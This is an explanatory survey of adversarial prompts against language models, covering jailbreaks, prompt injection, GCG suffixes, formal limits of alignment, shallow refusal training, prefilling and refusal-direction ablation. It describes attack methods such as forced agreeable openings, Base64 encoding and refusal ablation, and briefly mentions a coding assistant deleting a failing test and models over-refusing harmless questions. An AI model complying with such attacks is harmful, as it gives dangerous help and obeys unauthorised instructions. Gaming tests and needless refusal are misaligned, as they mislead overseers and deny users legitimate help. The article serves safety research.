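# Adversarial prompts: why so many exist, how they are found and how developers train against them

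## Language models, adversarial prompts and what counts as a failure

An adversarial prompt is an input that makes a language model do something its developers trained it not to do. The model may give instructions it would normally refuse, obey a stranger's text as if its owner had written it, or answer an innocent question in a way nobody wanted. Developers search for such prompts before they release a model, as attackers do afterwards. The search is hard mostly because of the way these models produce text.

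### How a model produces a response

A large language model is a neural network that works on tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a score for every entry in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again, until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore a product, with each token's probability depending on everything before it:

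P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Drawing tokens is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. The program divides each token's score z by the temperature T, then gives the token a probability proportional to exp(z/T). If two tokens' scores differ by 2, the higher-scoring token is about 7 times as likely as the other at temperature 1, about 55 times as likely at 0.5, and less than 3 times as likely at 2. At temperature 0, the program always picks the highest-scoring token.

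The prompt is usually longer than what the user typed. In a chatbot, it begins with a system prompt, which contains the application developer's instructions, and may also include earlier turns of the conversation, web pages and the output of other programs. The network receives all of this as one sequence of tokens.

A language model's probabilities come from training in two broad stages. In pretraining, the developer trains the network to predict the next token across a vast body of text, much of it from the internet. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of text, including kinds the developer doesn't want. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a typical second stage. People write ideal answers for the model to imitate. Other people compare pairs of answers,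 and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their preferences. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

Safety training is the part of this later stage that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and ignore illegitimate instructions. It shifts probability from compliance to these responses but leaves the abilities from pretraining largely intact, so an attacker can hope to recover them. Because the conversion from scores to probabilities never yields an exact zero, even a thoroughly trained model retains some probability of complying, although many services cut off the least likely tokens before sampling.

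### Unusual prompts and unusual responses

A model's most probable behaviour on a prompt is the kind of response that has most of the probability. Responses are grouped by kind because any single wording of a long answer is extremely unlikely. The probability of a refusal, for example, is the sum of the probabilities of all the differently worded refusals. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the term "elicitation probability" for the chance that one response to a given prompt shows a particular unwanted behaviour.

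An unwanted response can be a likely response to an unusual prompt or an unlikely response to an ordinary one. Suppose developers trained a cookery assistant to answer in English. When a user asks how long to boil an egg and pastes forty lines of French verse under the question, the assistant replies in French nine times out of ten, so a French reply is expected even though the prompt is odd. When another user sends the ordinary prompt, with only the question about the egg, the assistant replies in French once in 100,000 times.

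A tester who asks the plain question 1,000 times has a 99% chance of seeing only English replies. If the public asks it a million times a day, the assistant will still produce about ten French ones. Jones and colleagues warn that a model can similarly look safe in a small trial and reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. Repeating the plain question would eventually expose these French replies, but a tester would still have to think of the French verse or find it by some kind of search.

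The overall failure rate, which covers both cases, is the sum of D(x) × p(x) over all prompts, where D(x) is the share of prompt x in some stated population of prompts, the reference distribution, and p(x) is its elicitation probability. The verse prompt has a tiny D and a large p, and the plain question has the reverse. Prompts like the verse prompt can add almost nothing to the overall rate even when one of them is enough for an attacker.

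Real cases fall somewhere between these two. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 undisguised harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and another language model labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Across all 20 responses, the label varied for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model. Across the five responses at temperature 1, it varied for 13% to 24%. Even at temperature 0, where all five responses should match, it varied for 5% to 12%, which Larsen attributes to rounding differences on graphics processors and inconsistent labelling.

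A change from refusal to a partial answer counts as much in these numbers as a change from refusal to full compliance, so they don't measure how often a model fails dangerously.

Dismissing them would be equally wrong. The changes cluster where the rules are vague: 89% of the copyright requests were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. But a single response is not enough to show how a model behaves on a prompt.

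### Three kinds of failure

Failures also differ in who wants them. The user wants the failure in a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse, for instance by presenting the request as part of a story or writing it in a cipher.

A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions from a source that has no authority to give them. Models are vulnerable because they receive instructions and data in a single sequence of tokens, with no separate channel for each. Vassilev and colleagues compare prompt injection to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database executes commands that someone typed into a form. They call an injection direct when the user types it and indirect when it arrives in a document, web page or email that the system reads. Some job applicants have hidden white text in their résumés to make a screening model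 rate them well. In that case, the victim is the employer running the model. An injection can do more harm if the model can also send messages or run code.

The categories overlap, because an injection can contain a jailbreak. Willison (2024), a programmer who helped to popularise the term prompt injection, complains that people keep using it to mean jailbreaking. The confusion matters in practice, because training a model to refuse harmful content does little against an injected instruction to forward a message, since forwarding messages is not harmful in itself.

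Models also misbehave when no one is trying to make them. For example, a coding assistant deletes a failing test instead of fixing the fault, or a chatbot gives dangerous advice in reply to an everyday question. Vassilev and colleagues place failures outside adversarial use beyond the scope of their field. That boundary is rather artificial for anyone deciding whether a model is fit for release, because the user suffers the failure whether or not someone planned it.

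The presence of an attacker changes which measure of failure matters. If a determined attacker is searching for prompts that make the model fail, the developer has to worry about the worst prompt the attacker can find, however rarely it appears in normal traffic. If there is no attacker, the average failure rate over the prompts people actually send is the better guide.

### Judges, success rates and access

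*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) formally describes the usual test of whether a model's response counts as a failure. The tester starts with a list of goals, which are harmful requests. An attack rewrites each request and sends it to the target model. A judge checks the response against the original request and returns 1 if the attack succeeded or 0 if it did not. The judge may be a person, a program that looks for set phrases or another language model, and researchers dispute how far to trust each. The target includes its settings, so a tester who changes the temperature or the system prompt is testing a different system.

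The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which at least one permitted attempt produces a failure. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name is misleading, because the rate counts test cases rather than attempts. Suppose a tester makes 50 attempts at each of 100 test cases. If 40 of the 5,000 attempts succeed, spread over 30 test cases, the attack success rate is 30%, although only 0.8% of attempts worked.

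Attackers also differ in how much of the model they can see. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and gradients. A gradient shows how much a small change to each number in the input would raise or lower some quantity, such as the chance of a failure, so the attacker can use it to guide the search. An attacker with black-box access can only send prompts and read outputs, like most people who use a commercial chatbot. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it, and attacks developed on that model sometimes also work on closed models.

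### From image classifiers to chatbots

The study of such attacks is older than chatbots. In 2004 researchers were already showing how spammers could get past simple learned filters. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, then coined the term adversarial examples for images with tiny, deliberate alterations that make a neural network misclassify them. They took an image x that a classifier f labelled correctly, chose a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest alteration r that would produce it:

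minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l

Szegedy and colleagues' search succeeded for every image they tried, with changes that a person could hardly see. On handwritten digits, random noise heavy enough to make the digits barely readable left accuracy at 51%, while crafted changes about a sixteenth as large reduced it to zero. Images altered to fool one network also fooled others, with error rates on other digit classifiers ranging from 2% to 87%. The researchers described the failures as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling would rarely hit.

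Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simpler explanation. Consider a linear model that multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Shift every input by a tiny amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, and the output moves by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. With 150,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.01 and a shift of 0.007, the output moves by 10.5, though no single input has changed noticeably. Neural networks, they argued, behave linearly enough to share the weakness. Their fast gradient sign method applies the same idea in one step, adding

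η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

to the image, where J is the error that training tries to reduce, θ the network's weights and y the correct label. One digit classifier misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images. Adversarial training, which means training on inputs chosen because they make the model fail, cut that to 17.9%, but the retrained network was still highly confident in its remaining mistakes.

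The linear account did not settle why these weaknesses exist. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that researchers still do not fully understand the cause and that even robustness to small changes in images remains largely unsolved. Theoretical work continues, for instance in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

Language models brought the problem to many more people. In May 2022 the security company Preamble reported to OpenAI that a user's text could override the instructions given to its model GPT-3, and the name "prompt injection" spread that September. ChatGPT appeared late that year, and its users were soon trading jailbreaks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) treats prompt injection and jailbreaks as instances of the problem researchers had studied in image classifiers for a decade.

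Searching is harder in text, however, because an attacker can change a pixel by any small amount, but there is nothing halfway between two tokens. A gradient may point in a promising direction where no token lies, which makes the methods that work well on images much less efficient. Even the smallest edit can also change the meaning, as when deleting "not" reverses a sentence. A slightly altered picture of a panda keeps its correct label, but a slightly altered request may ask for something else, and a compliant answer to it may be harmless. A judge therefore has to compare the response with the original request.

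Attacks on language models also have no natural size limit. Image researchers limit how much an attack can change a picture, because if the change turned a cat into a dog, "dog" would be the correct answer. Rando and colleagues observe that no such limit makes sense for jailbreaks, since a harmful response is unacceptable whatever the prompt looked like. The attacker can write one word or a hundred pages, in any language or style. This freedom helps people as well as programs find attacks. People regularly write jailbreaks and prompt injections that work, whereas hardly anyone could alter the right pixels in an image by hand.

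## How many prompts can break a model

An attacker who can write anything has an enormous number of prompts to choose from. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a typical size, there are 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, possible strings of 20 tokens, which is about the length of a sentence. Suppose only one in 10³⁰ of these strings works as an attack. Nobody has measured the real share, but even this deliberately tiny one leaves 10⁷⁰ attacks. If a developer found a billion of them and trained the model to resist each one individually, about 10⁷⁰ would remain.

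With the same numbers, attacks are numerous but the chance of hitting one at random is tiny. A tester who drew 20-token strings at random would need about 10³⁰ draws to hit an attack, which would take about 30 trillion years at a billion draws per second. An attacker therefore needs some guidance, such as the model's gradients or a human idea. The effort needed to find an attack with that guidance is what matters to the developer, and the number of attacks is a poor measure of it. A fix that removed 999 of every 1,000 attacks would be a big improvement but would still leave 10⁶⁷ attacks.

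### Which prompts are in the count

Among all possible strings, safe prompts almost certainly outnumber those that break a model. Nearly every random string of 20 tokens is gibberish, and gibberish rarely gets a harmful answer. In the example above, safe strings outnumber attacks by 10³⁰ to one.

The claim is also false for the prompts people send, at least for any model fit to release, because 10⁷⁰ strings that nobody types barely affect the overall failure rate.

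In *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether small random changes to a harmful request can get a model to comply. They tried 25 variants of each of 450 requests on 17 models at temperature 0. In some variants they changed, inserted or deleted characters at random, up to 5% of the request's length. In others they added a random string of the same size. On safety-trained models from the Llama 3, Phi 3 and Qwen 2 families, the variants raised the share of requests that got a compliant answer by up to 11 to 21 percentage points. Changing characters throughout the request worked better than adding a string, sometimes twice as well.

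Part of that gain came from having 25 tries. Vega and colleagues also sampled 25 responses to the unaltered request, and the variants mostly did no better than this repeated sampling, though deleting characters still helped on a few models. Even so, if a model complies with at least one of 25 random variants of a request, successful attacks near that request are far more common than one in 10³⁰.

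Variants of one request can also differ greatly in how often they elicit harmful responses. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, made 100 noisy variants of each harmful request and sampled 300 responses to every variant from small open models. Most of the noise was added to the numerical vectors that represent the tokens inside the network. Biroli set its strength so that about 1% to 5% of responses were harmful, so the average rate doesn't show how common successful prompts are, but the spread between variants is informative. In the fitted model, the share of variants whose probability of eliciting a harmful response is below a fraction f of the highest value for that request is f^b. For a typical request at temperature 1, b is about 0.14 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 2.5 on Gemma-2-9B. Half of the Llama variants therefore have less than 1% of the top probability, and a few variants produce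 most of the harmful responses. On Gemma, the median variant has about three-quarters of the top probability, so it matters little which variant an attacker uses.

*Manifold of Failure* (2026) sorts a wider range of prompts into cells and scores each cell by how far the responses depart from intended behaviour, counting scores above 0.5 as failures. On Llama-3-8B, 370 of the 394 filled cells failed. On GPT-OSS-20B, 146 of 227 failed, with safe cells scattered among them, so a small change to a prompt could flip the result. On GPT-5-Mini none failed, although the average score of 0.47 was just below the threshold. A cell may hold many prompts or few, so these figures don't show what share of prompts failed, but they do suggest that the number of rewordings that can break a model varies enormously from one model to the next.

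### Adversarial suffixes in bulk

The best direct evidence that attacks are abundant comes from adversarial suffixes. These are short runs of tokens, usually gibberish, that a program appends to a harmful request. The standard program, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses the model's gradients to choose tokens that make the answer more likely to begin with agreement.

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, used GCG to build 1,200 suffixes on the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. They then combined each suffix with 741 requests, giving nearly 900,000 prompts. Most of the suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests (about 15), and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. This breadth was a by-product, because GCG had optimized each suffix only to make the model begin its reply to one request agreeably.

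Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 requests by changing only the program's random seed, and repeated this on four models, for 10,000 suffixes per model. Some suffixes failed on the request they were built for but worked on others. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one explained less than 5% of the variation in success, so a suffix is only loosely tied to the topic of its original request. Suffixes worked widely on Qwen 2.5 but much more rarely on Llama 3.2, and on every model they succeeded far more often on some requests than on others.

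If working suffixes have so much in common, a program might learn to produce them without a search. In *SALSA*, Rajput and Subramanyam (2026) trained a small generator on 1,686 suffixes from Ben-Tov and colleagues' collection. The generator then produced new suffixes of up to 20 tokens without seeing the request. The researchers tested these on 100 requests and counted a request as broken if any suffix tried with it worked. The target model, Llama-2-13b-chat, had not been used to produce the training suffixes.

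| Suffixes drawn per request | Requests broken | Expected if each suffix independently had a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 15 | 48% | 54% |
| 25 | 73% | 72% |
| 50 | 84% | 92% |
| 100 | 96% | 99% |

Rajput and Subramanyam conclude that the generator had found a broad region of weak suffixes. A generator that had memorised a few reliable ones would have done nearly as well with one draw as with 100. The last column, a simple calculation from their one-draw result, supports their conclusion, although that result rests on only five successes. With 100 draws, the generator also broke GPT-4o, a closed model from 2024, on 45% of the requests.

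All three experiments depend on GCG, so they sample only the attacks that one search program finds and can't measure how common attacks are among all strings. The target models are also small or old, and current models may have far fewer adversarial suffixes.

### One fix can stop many attacks

Patching may be feasible despite the number of attacks, because one patch may stop many of them. Many working strings are near-copies of each other. If the last token of a 20-token attack can be anything, that one attack accounts for 100,000 strings in the count. Attacks that look unrelated may also rely on the same internal process.

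Ben-Tov and colleagues traced such a process in GCG suffixes. In a chat prompt, a few fixed tokens follow the user's text and mark the start of the model's turn. When the researchers blocked the flow of information from the suffix to these tokens in 1,000 successful attacks, the attacks consistently failed. Copying the activity at these tokens from a successful attack into a failed one made most of the failed attacks succeed. The suffixes were crowding out the harmful request's influence at the point where the model begins its answer.

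Damping this one effect at least halved the success of the attacks, with little loss of usefulness. No developer could have achieved that by listing suffixes. The same finding can also strengthen attacks, since rewarding the effect during the search made suffixes up to five times as widely effective. Damping is unlikely to work as well against jailbreaks written in plain language, because the handwritten ones that Ben-Tov and colleagues examined showed the effect much more weakly.

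The boundaries of a family of prompts can be surprising. Vega and colleagues tested a version of Zephyr that other researchers had trained against 20-token GCG suffixes. It also resisted random suffixes, including longer ones, but the protection faded as the suffixes got shorter. The model had also begun refusing harmless questions that ended in gibberish, apparently because it had learned to treat the gibberish itself as the warning sign.

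### A theorem about long prompts

Experiments can only show that attacks exist for particular models. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried to prove that they must exist for any model that retains some tendency to behave badly. They treat the model's distribution over text as a mixture:

P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

P₋ is the text a badly behaved writer would produce, P₊ is the text a well-behaved one would produce, and α is the weight on the bad writer before any prompt. The two writers are used because pretraining text comes from many sources, some of them nasty. Safety training makes α small but leaves it above zero.

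A prompt then acts as evidence about which writer is at work. Suppose each prompt token favours P₋ by β nats on average, meaning that it is typically e^β times as likely to come from the bad writer as from the good one. By Bayes' rule, after n such tokens,

odds on P₋ = α / (1 − α) × e^(βn)

The odds on P₋ reach one to one after about ln(1/α)/β tokens. If α is 10⁻⁶ and β is 0.5, so that each token is about 1.6 times as likely under P₋, this takes 28 tokens. Ten tokens later the odds are about 150 to one. If further safety training cut α a thousandfold, to 10⁻⁹, the attacker would need only 14 more tokens, because each token multiplies the odds.

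The theorem itself measures prompts in sentences, with β as the average evidence per sentence. It uses a score for behaviour that runs from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). If the average score of P₋ never rises above some negative number γ, whatever the prompt, then for any small ε there is a prompt of

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences that brings the whole model's average below γ + ε. Wolf and colleagues construct the prompt by sampling text from P₋ itself. They also prove that most sufficiently long samples from P₋ will work, given a limit on how much the evidence varies. Among those samples, breaking prompts really do outnumber safe ones, but ordinary users don't send them.

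Some common defences help little more than reducing α. If the developer generates N responses and shows only the best-behaved one, the required prompt length grows by ln(N)/β, so choosing from 1,000 responses adds the same 14 tokens in the example. A system prompt that demonstrates good behaviour helps more, because the attack's length must grow in proportion to the system prompt's length. In a conversation, the model's own refusals also become evidence for P₊ that the attacker has to outweigh.

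Nobody knows how to extract P₋ from a model, so to test the theory, Wolf and colleagues used a stand-in, a copy of Llama 2 13B chat fine-tuned to behave badly. For Llama models, they estimated ln(1/α) at between 18 and 30 and β at between 5 and 20 nats per sentence, so a few sentences should be enough. When they fed text from the badly behaved copy to the original chat model, it began giving bad responses after about three sentences, and a default system prompt delayed this by about one sentence. The behaviours tested were disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, which are quite different from the dangerous instructions that most jailbreaks are meant to elicit.

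They also found that β was about five times as large for the safety-trained model as for the pretrained one. They take this only as a hint, and conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out. Safety training could then shorten the prompt needed to elicit that behaviour. In the token example, cutting α to 10⁻⁹ while doubling β to 1 would reduce the required length from 28 tokens to 21.

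### How far the mixture assumption holds

Wolf and colleagues point out that any distribution can be split into two parts, so the mixture formula alone does not restrict the model. The restriction comes from the other conditions, which are that P₋ must stay bad after every possible prompt and that α must be a fixed number. Together they require the model to give every text, however long, at least α times the probability that P₋ gives it.

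Safety training could violate that requirement. If a developer trained a model to refuse after long passages of villainous text, and the refusals became more reliable as the passage grew, the probability of a long villainous passage followed by a harmful answer would shrink faster than any fixed α allows. The theorem would then no longer apply. A chat model might also learn that a user's villainous text says little about how the assistant should reply, whereas the mixture treats all the text as coming from one writer.

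The theorem covers only a model with fixed weights and enough room for the prompt. It does not account for a separate filter that blocks a response before the user sees it. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could serve as a guardrail, but a limit of a few sentences would make most chatbots useless.

Some evidence from real models favours the mixture picture. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024), Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues studied how quickly models pick up a behaviour from examples in the prompt. They fitted a curve, derived from Bayes' rule, with one term for the behaviour's starting weight and others for how strongly each example favours it. They compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after safety training and found, as Wolf and colleagues' account predicts, that the training had lowered the starting weight of harmful behaviour without making it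 harder to bring back through examples.

Arora and colleagues' results were less clear-cut for small models trained on artificial data. Non-Bayesian curves fitted those results about as well, although the Bayesian curve best predicted the effect of many examples from that of a few. Light fine-tuning on one of five artificial sources mostly shifted the starting weights. Heavier fine-tuning also damaged the models' knowledge of the other four sources, and larger models needed more fine-tuning for the same effect. So training can in principle do more than shrink α, but in practice it is hard to do so without also destroying abilities that users want.

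### A different route to the same conclusion

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reach a similar conclusion by counting possible answers. They split a prompt into a concept, such as a dangerous device, and a query, the wording around it. The attacker may change only the query. For each harmful concept, they consider n possible answers, H of them harmful, and count an attack as successful if the harmful answers have a total probability of at least some small p.

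When n is large, nearly every way of spreading probability over the list gives the harmful answers a total close to H/n. With 10,000 answers, 1,000 of them harmful, the total is almost always close to 10%. If p is 1%, the safe region contains only a tiny fraction of the possible distributions. Su and colleagues argue that real lists look like this, because pretraining text contains many harmful answers and developers can write only a limited number of safe ones.

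A safety-trained model is not a random point in that space, of course, and the theorem allows for this. It puts the attacker's chance of success at no less than

1 − γₛ × (1 − Φ(a))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The quantity a rises with the number of harmful answers and with ε, the distance the attacker can push the model's output by rewording. The factor γₛ measures how densely trained models cluster in the part of the safe region that lies beyond the attacker's reach. If they cluster densely enough, the bound falls below zero and guarantees nothing. Dense clustering there is exactly what safety training is meant to achieve, so the title's "impossible" depends on how badly the training falls short.

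The chance in this formula is also taken over the models that training might produce, so neither theorem estimates what share of prompts are attacks. Wolf and colleagues give a method for constructing an attack prompt and a length for it, which Su and colleagues do not. Su and colleagues also assume that rewording can move the output a distance ε towards harm, which is much of what an attacker would have to demonstrate. However, they consider whole answers, while Wolf and colleagues guarantee only that the next sentence will be bad. Both papers assume that safety training makes harmful answers less likely without eliminating them.

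Su and colleagues used their theory to change preference training. This training normally keeps a model close to an earlier version of itself, including that version's answers to harmful requests. They instead kept the model close to the answers the earlier version gave when a reminder about ethical standards preceded the request. Average attack success over eleven kinds of test fell from 42% to 37%. This small improvement is consistent with their theory, but also with several other explanations.

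## Why safety training leaves gaps

Neither theorem explains why a model that refuses a plain request will answer the same request when it is written in code or followed by gibberish. Researchers have looked for causes in the training data, the wording of responses and the activity inside the network.

### Conflicting goals

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two causes that later papers still use as a starting point. One is competing objectives. Training rewards a chat model for continuing text plausibly, following instructions and refusing harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that puts these goals in conflict.

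One of their attacks tells the model to begin its reply with a cheerful phrase of agreement. Instruction training discourages the model from refusing such a harmless request. In pretraining text, a refusal would rarely follow that phrase, so once the model has written it, the model goes on to answer. Another attack tells the model not to apologize or use the words that refusals usually contain.

Researchers tested two kinds of adversarial prompt on 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own testing. One kind told the model how to begin its answer, and the other gave it rules against refusing. GPT-4 complied with 22% of the requests when told to begin agreeably and 6% when told to begin with "Hello!". It complied with 25% under the rules against refusing and with none when those rules were reversed. The content of the instructions therefore matters, but the gap between the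 two openings is only five requests, and the agreeable opening never worked on Claude v1.3.

Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the training objective. The method used to train GPT-4 penalises a model for moving too far from its pretrained version, so safety always competes with plausible continuation. They conclude that a larger model would have the same problem, but this is an inference, because they could not inspect or vary the companies' training.

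### Inputs that safety training missed

Their other cause is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can learn to read a form of input in which it was never trained to refuse requests. One example is Base64, which rewrites ordinary text as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. When Wei and colleagues encoded the requests and asked for encoded answers, GPT-4 complied with 34% and Claude v1.3 with 38%. The two models' ability to read Base64 made them more vulnerable than the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which complied with 3%, mostly because it could not make sense of the input.

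Encoding only the request worked much less often, on 9% of requests with GPT-4 and none with Claude. This suggests that unfamiliar input is not the whole explanation. Wei and colleagues suggest that encoding the reply as well helps because how a reply begins affects whether the model goes on to refuse.

Developers can block one kind of attack by training on it. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack in the study, including one that worked on GPT-4 for 75% of the requests. It seems to have learned to avoid the format, since it also refused a harmless question asked in the same role-play. But for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 attacks still worked on it.

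The strongest attacks combined several techniques, and the best combination worked on 94% of requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports further support for mismatched generalisation from attacks that combine techniques a model resists individually. Combinations are hard for developers to cover because 20 techniques make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. However, neither explanation is precise enough to predict which combination will work on which model, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the two explanations as a hypothesis.

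### The first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mostly changes how a response begins. The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x splits into two factors:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

Suppose training cuts the probability that a model produces the first token of a harmful reply from 0.5 to 0.0001, but leaves the probability that it then completes the reply at 0.9. The model will look very safe in ordinary tests, but an attacker who can get it to produce the first token will get the rest nine times out of ten.

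To test this shortcut, Qi and colleagues took pretrained models without any safety training and started their replies with the first words of a refusal. When replies began with "I apologize, but I cannot", Llama 2 7B's rate of harmful answers to 330 harmful requests fell from 69% to 2%, and Gemma 7B's fell from 85% to 1%. Pretrained models already tend to continue a refusal once it has begun, so safety training only has to teach them the opening words.

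Evidence suggests that safety training changes little beyond the first few tokens of a model's reply. Researchers compared chat models with their pretrained versions, token by token, along harmful answers. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give the next token the same probabilities and grows as they differ. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. The researchers then wrote the beginning of a harmful answer into the chat model's reply, a technique called prefilling. Llama 2 7B Chat went on to give harmful content in 42% of cases when 5 tokens were supplied and in 57% when 40 were.

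Safety training gives a model little practice at recovering once it has started a harmful answer. People who write example answers for training don't begin a harmful explanation and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own responses, and once these reliably open with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening that it could learn to recover from.

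To test this explanation, Qi and colleagues gave the chat model extra training that included 256 harmful requests, often with part of a harmful answer before the refusal. Afterwards, prefilling 40 tokens succeeded in under 5% of cases, and the success rate of GCG suffixes on the same set of requests fell from 37% to 18%. This strongly supports the account of prefilling, but suffixes still sometimes worked, so a lack of depth can't be the only weakness.

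Later measurements mostly agree. *Align in Depth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tracked Llama 3 8B through harmful answers and found that, from the second token to the eighth, the safety-trained version was about as likely to continue as the pretrained one, and sometimes more likely. It also found that activations for harmful and harmless responses became harder to tell apart as the responses went on. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), however, inserted the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of a response, read the activations there, and found that the signs of harm became clearer further into the response. A model may therefore carry the information that its answer is harmful without using it to stop.

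*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation for why safety training is shallow. After "I cannot", the rest of a refusal is already likely, so the gradients at later positions are small and training mainly adjusts the opening. Training on more refusals of the usual kind would also mainly adjust the opening.

### A direction for refusal

Inside the network, each token has a long list of numbers, its activations, which every layer reads and adds to. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for refusal there. They averaged the activations over 128 harmful instructions, did the same for 128 harmless ones and subtracted:

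r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

They computed this difference at every layer, and at each of the few tokens between the instruction and the reply, and kept the version that controlled refusal best. To remove it from an activation x, they subtracted the part of x that lies along it:

x′ = x − r̂(r̂ · x)

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. Across 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, removing the direction made models answer harmful requests they had refused. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones, and one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. This is better evidence than a correlation, since changing the activations changed the behaviour both ways.

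Removing the direction did not always stop refusals. Without it, Llama 2 7B complied with 80% of one set of harmful requests when it had no system prompt, but only 23% with its default system prompt.

Later studies have found that refusal has more structure. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes two from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal direction while leaving the harmfulness direction in place. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) identified different directions for 11 kinds of refusal, although steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. In the small models that *Breaking Refusal in the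 First Half* (2026) examined, no single direction, layer or attention head carried refusal. The 2024 result therefore describes many models well but is not a universal rule.

In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) swapped parts of the activations between 42 matched pairs of requests on the open model OLMo-3. The model's moral judgements depended on a broad set of moral features formed in pretraining, but refusal responded to little more than a single cue for harm. About three-quarters of what drove refusal lay outside those moral features. If this is right, a prompt that hides the cue could get the model to answer a request it would judge to be wrong. The result comes from one model, and in a Llama model refusal did draw on broader moral content.

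### How suffixes capture attention

An attacker who can only write prompts can still weaken the refusal direction, though not delete it. Arditi and colleagues tested one GCG suffix on a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model. With the suffix attached, harmful requests produced about as little of the refusal direction as harmless ones. Random suffixes of the same length had no such effect.

The cause lay in attention, the part of the network that moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. Certain attention components normally respond to the harmful words in a request and write to the refusal direction. The suffix shifted their attention from the request to itself.

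Ben-Tov and colleagues, whose blocking experiments located this process at the tokens just before the reply, also measured its strength. If a is everything attention delivers to the last of those tokens in some layer, and a_S is the part that comes from the suffix, the suffix's dominance is

(a_S · a) / ‖a‖²

The scores of all the tokens add up to 1. GCG suffixes scored about 1.5 times as high as other kinds of suffix, and the suffixes that worked on the most requests tended to score highest.

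One experiment tested whether adversarial suffixes work by capturing the model's attention or only by getting it to begin its reply agreeably. The researchers wrote an agreeable opening into the reply and then blocked the suffix's influence. For most suffixes, more than 60% of the attacks that had worked now failed, so the suffix had supplied more than an agreeable opening.

### Models that reason before they answer

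Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before the final answer, which should give them a chance to correct a bad start. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested the refusal direction on one such model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, using 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. They pushed the model's activations away from refusal and varied what happened to the reasoning.

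| Activations pushed away from refusal | Reasoning | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original | 39% |
| Yes | Removed | 70% |
| Yes | Written afresh during the push | 94% |
| No | Taken from the 94% condition | 48% |

The original reasoning restrained the model, and altered reasoning alone produced much of the effect. Refusal in this model therefore depends on the written reasoning as well as the activation direction. This makes tampering with activations less effective, but it also lets attackers target the reasoning.

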